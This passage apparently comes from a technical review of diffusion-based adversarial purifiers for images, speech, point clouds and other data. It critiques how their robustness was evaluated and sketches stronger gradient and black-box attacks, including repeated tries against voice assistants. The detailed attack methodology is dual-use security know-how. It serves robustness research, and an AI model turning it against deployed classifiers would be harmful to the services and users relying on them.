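| Kassis and colleagues | Low-frequency attack, corrected checkpointing | Majority of 128 | 3.13 |

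The 17.19% comes from a somewhat harsh test. Kassis and colleagues checked ten runs after every attack step and stopped at the first error. Over 100 steps, an image could face up to 1,000 runs, and an error in one of them doesn't mean the image would cause an error in ten new runs. They also overstate their improvement over DiffHammer's version of PGD. Their table lists its result on DiffPure as 36.91%, but that is its result on GDMP. Its DiffPure result is 31.05%, so the gap is about 14 points instead of 20.

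A majority vote over several runs protects against retries. If each run is right 80% of the time, at least six of ten runs are right 97% of the time. Voting helps only when the right answer is the most common one, and it multiplies the computation. Running AudioPure ten times in sequence on a one-second clip would take about ten seconds. DiffuseDef, the purifier for text, already averages over ten copies, and DMBP, the purifier for robot sensors, averages over 50.

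Voting failed against Kassis and colleagues' low-frequency attack, which makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels instead of altering each pixel separately. The attack is limited by a perceptual measure of how visible the changes are instead of the usual budget, so its 3.13% isn't directly comparable with the other results. The reasoning could still apply to sound and shapes, because independent noise on each number hides changes that vary from one number to the next better than it hides broad, smooth ones.

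Retries matter more for some systems than for others. A login service can lock an account after a few failures, but an attacker may be able to play the same recording to a voice assistant repeatedly. Kassis and colleagues make the same point about spam filters, which often keep no record of earlier attempts.

### The attacks on other kinds of data

The table below compares the attacks on 13 purifiers for sound, point clouds and other data. A dash means the entry doesn't apply, usually because the settings are for an attack on the model alone, without the purifier. "Uninformed" means the attacker didn't take the purifier into account.

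| System | Attack through purifier? | Gradient method | EOT samples | Iterations | Black-box attack on full system | Test inputs | Outside test under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioPure, spoken digits | Yes | Adjoint | Several sizes, shown only in a graph | 10–150 | FAKEBOB | Number not stated | Unsigned web page, lower accuracy |
| Kühne and colleagues' purifier, Deep Speech | No | – | – | – | No | 900 clips | On Whisper, uninformed |
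| WavePurifier | No | – | – | – | No | 100 recordings per attack | None found |
| DAP | No | – | – | – | No | 1,000 pairs | Only by overlapping authors |
| Mask Diffusion Detector | No | – | – | – | No | 1,000 attacked recordings | None found |
| PnP-Diff | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | 50 | No | 4,000 pairs | None found |
| PointDP | Partly | Adjoint, labelled BPDA | Not stated | 200 | SPSA, Nattack | 128 objects | In the PCLD paper, uninformed |
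| Ada3Diff | Yes | BPDA | Not stated | 100 | None reported | ModelNet40 objects | In the PWAVEP paper, uninformed |
| PCLD | No | – | – | – | No | ModelNet40 objects | None found |
| Power-grid purifier | No | – | – | – | No | About 490 events | None found |
| Network-traffic purifier | No | – | – | – | No | Records from two datasets | None found |
| DiffuseDef, black-box tests | Yes | – | – | 877 queries on average for TextFooler on AG News | TextFooler, TextBugger, BERT-Attack | Texts from three datasets | None found |
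| DMBP | Yes | None, random search | – | 20 random tries | No separate check | Simulated robots | None found |

Seven of the 13 systems were tested with attacks that did not account for the purifier. DiffPure's accuracy was close to 90% in such a test but later fell below 50% under a stronger attack, so high scores for these seven systems are weak evidence that they can withstand an attacker who knows about the purifier. AudioPure and PointDP were tested more thoroughly, but both tests relied on the adjoint method. Ada3Diff's test used BPDA, which was even less effective than the adjoint method on images. In Lee and Kim's experiments, BPDA left DiffPure with 81.45% accuracy.

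The number of iterations can be a misleading measure of an attack's strength. AudioPure's accuracy levelled off after about 70 iterations, but accuracy can also level off when an attack has poor gradients. DiffPure's average accuracy was 70.74% after 150 total iterations of BPDA, whereas DiffHammer came close to its best result on DiffPure after about 20.

Accuracy under a black-box attack can also overstate a purifier's robustness. Lee and Kim tested their improved purifier with Square, a standard black-box attack, and it kept 89.38% accuracy, nearly as much as on clean images. PGD with surrogate gradients reduced this to 55.82%. So the gradients used against AudioPure may still be poor, even though FAKEBOB, a black-box attack, did less damage than PGD.

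Kassis and colleagues expect speech purifiers to have the same weaknesses because their gradient method doesn't depend on the kind of data, but they leave testing this to future work. None of the tests in the table uses their corrected gradients or DiffHammer. The results could differ for sound and point clouds because of purifier length and classifier design.

### Sound: exact gradients are affordable

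Lee and Kim could run ordinary backpropagation through up to 20 denoising steps of an image purifier with 40 GB of GPU memory. AudioPure uses only three steps on spoken digits, so computing exact gradients for it should be feasible.

The adjoint gradient can be inaccurate even with only three steps, because AudioPure's steps are large compared with its noise. Before the last step, the clip contains noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and that step is meant to remove all of it. An adjoint solver that starts from the purified clip would therefore evaluate the network on a noticeably different input than the forward pass did, as in the example with h = 0.5. Wu and colleagues describe their gradients as accurate but report no comparison with ordinary backpropagation.

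Better gradients could leave AudioPure's accuracy where it is or lower it a great deal. One clue is the size of the attacker's change relative to the purifier's noise. In AudioPure, the noise is about twelve times the budget for each sample, compared with about five times the budget for each colour value in DiffPure. That looks like a clear advantage for AudioPure, but a one-second clip has 16,000 numbers and a CIFAR-10 image only 3,072. Changing every number by the full budget gives

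- AudioPure: 0.002 · √16,000 / 0.0245 ≈ 10
- DiffPure: 0.063 · √3,072 / 0.32 ≈ 11
- PointDP: 0.05 · √3,072 / 0.11 ≈ 25

DiffPure's budget is 0.063 here because the diffusion model uses a scale from −1 to 1. The result is the length of the change, measured in standard deviations of the noise. By this measure, AudioPure hides the attack about as well as DiffPure, so there is little reason to expect it to be safer. The comparison is rough because it leaves out how well each denoiser and classifier handles the change.

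The denoising method may matter too. In ADBM's tests, cutting DiffPure's reverse process from 100 steps to ten lowered robust accuracy from 45.83% to 41.02% with the usual random sampler, but accuracy stayed at about 41% with DDIM, the sampler the power-grid purifier uses. Fewer steps may therefore reduce robustness somewhat when each step adds fresh noise. AudioPure differs from the shortened DiffPure, though, because it takes every step in its short schedule.

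### Point clouds: the classifier is part of the problem

Exact gradients through PointDP wouldn't be enough for a strong attack on every classifier. DGCNN and PCT use lists of nearest neighbours, and the gradient doesn't capture the effect of one neighbour replacing another. Most of the newer image attacks use gradients, so they could miss these changes, as PGD did on the adversarially trained versions of these networks.

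Averaging over noise doesn't remove this problem. Suppose a classifier's loss is 0 when a point lies to the left of a line and 1 to the right. With random noise on the point's position, the average loss rises smoothly as the point approaches the line from the left, so moving it closer helps the attacker. But in each run the loss is flat on both sides of the line, so every gradient is zero, and so is the average gradient that EOT computes.

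A black-box method such as SPSA can detect the rise, although it needs many runs to average out the noise. An attacker could also use SPSA for the classifier and backpropagation for the purifier. PointNet doesn't use neighbour lists, so it would be the simplest classifier for testing whether PointDP's own gradients are the problem.

An attack can also miss gradients that pass through the latent code. Sun and colleagues attacked PointDP's code directly, but that attack ignored the classifier. Their attack on the whole system, as written, computes gradients only through the points, not through the code. Kassis and colleagues show how much such an omission can matter in MimicDiffusion, an image purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the attacked image only as guidance. Its developers had reported 92.67% robust accuracy, but accuracy fell to 25.78% when the attack included gradients through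 the guidance, even with a majority vote over 128 runs.

Guidance from the attacked input can also make a purifier less robust. In Lee and Kim's tests of GDMP, one form of guidance raised accuracy on clean images from 87.70% to 93.75% but lowered robust accuracy from 38.44% to 6.88%. Under BPDA, robust accuracy barely changed, from 75.23% to 74.02%. PointDP's code and DAP's spectrogram differ from GDMP's guidance, but they also let information from the attacked input bypass the added noise. A test of either purifier should include that path in the gradient and compare results with and without the extra information.
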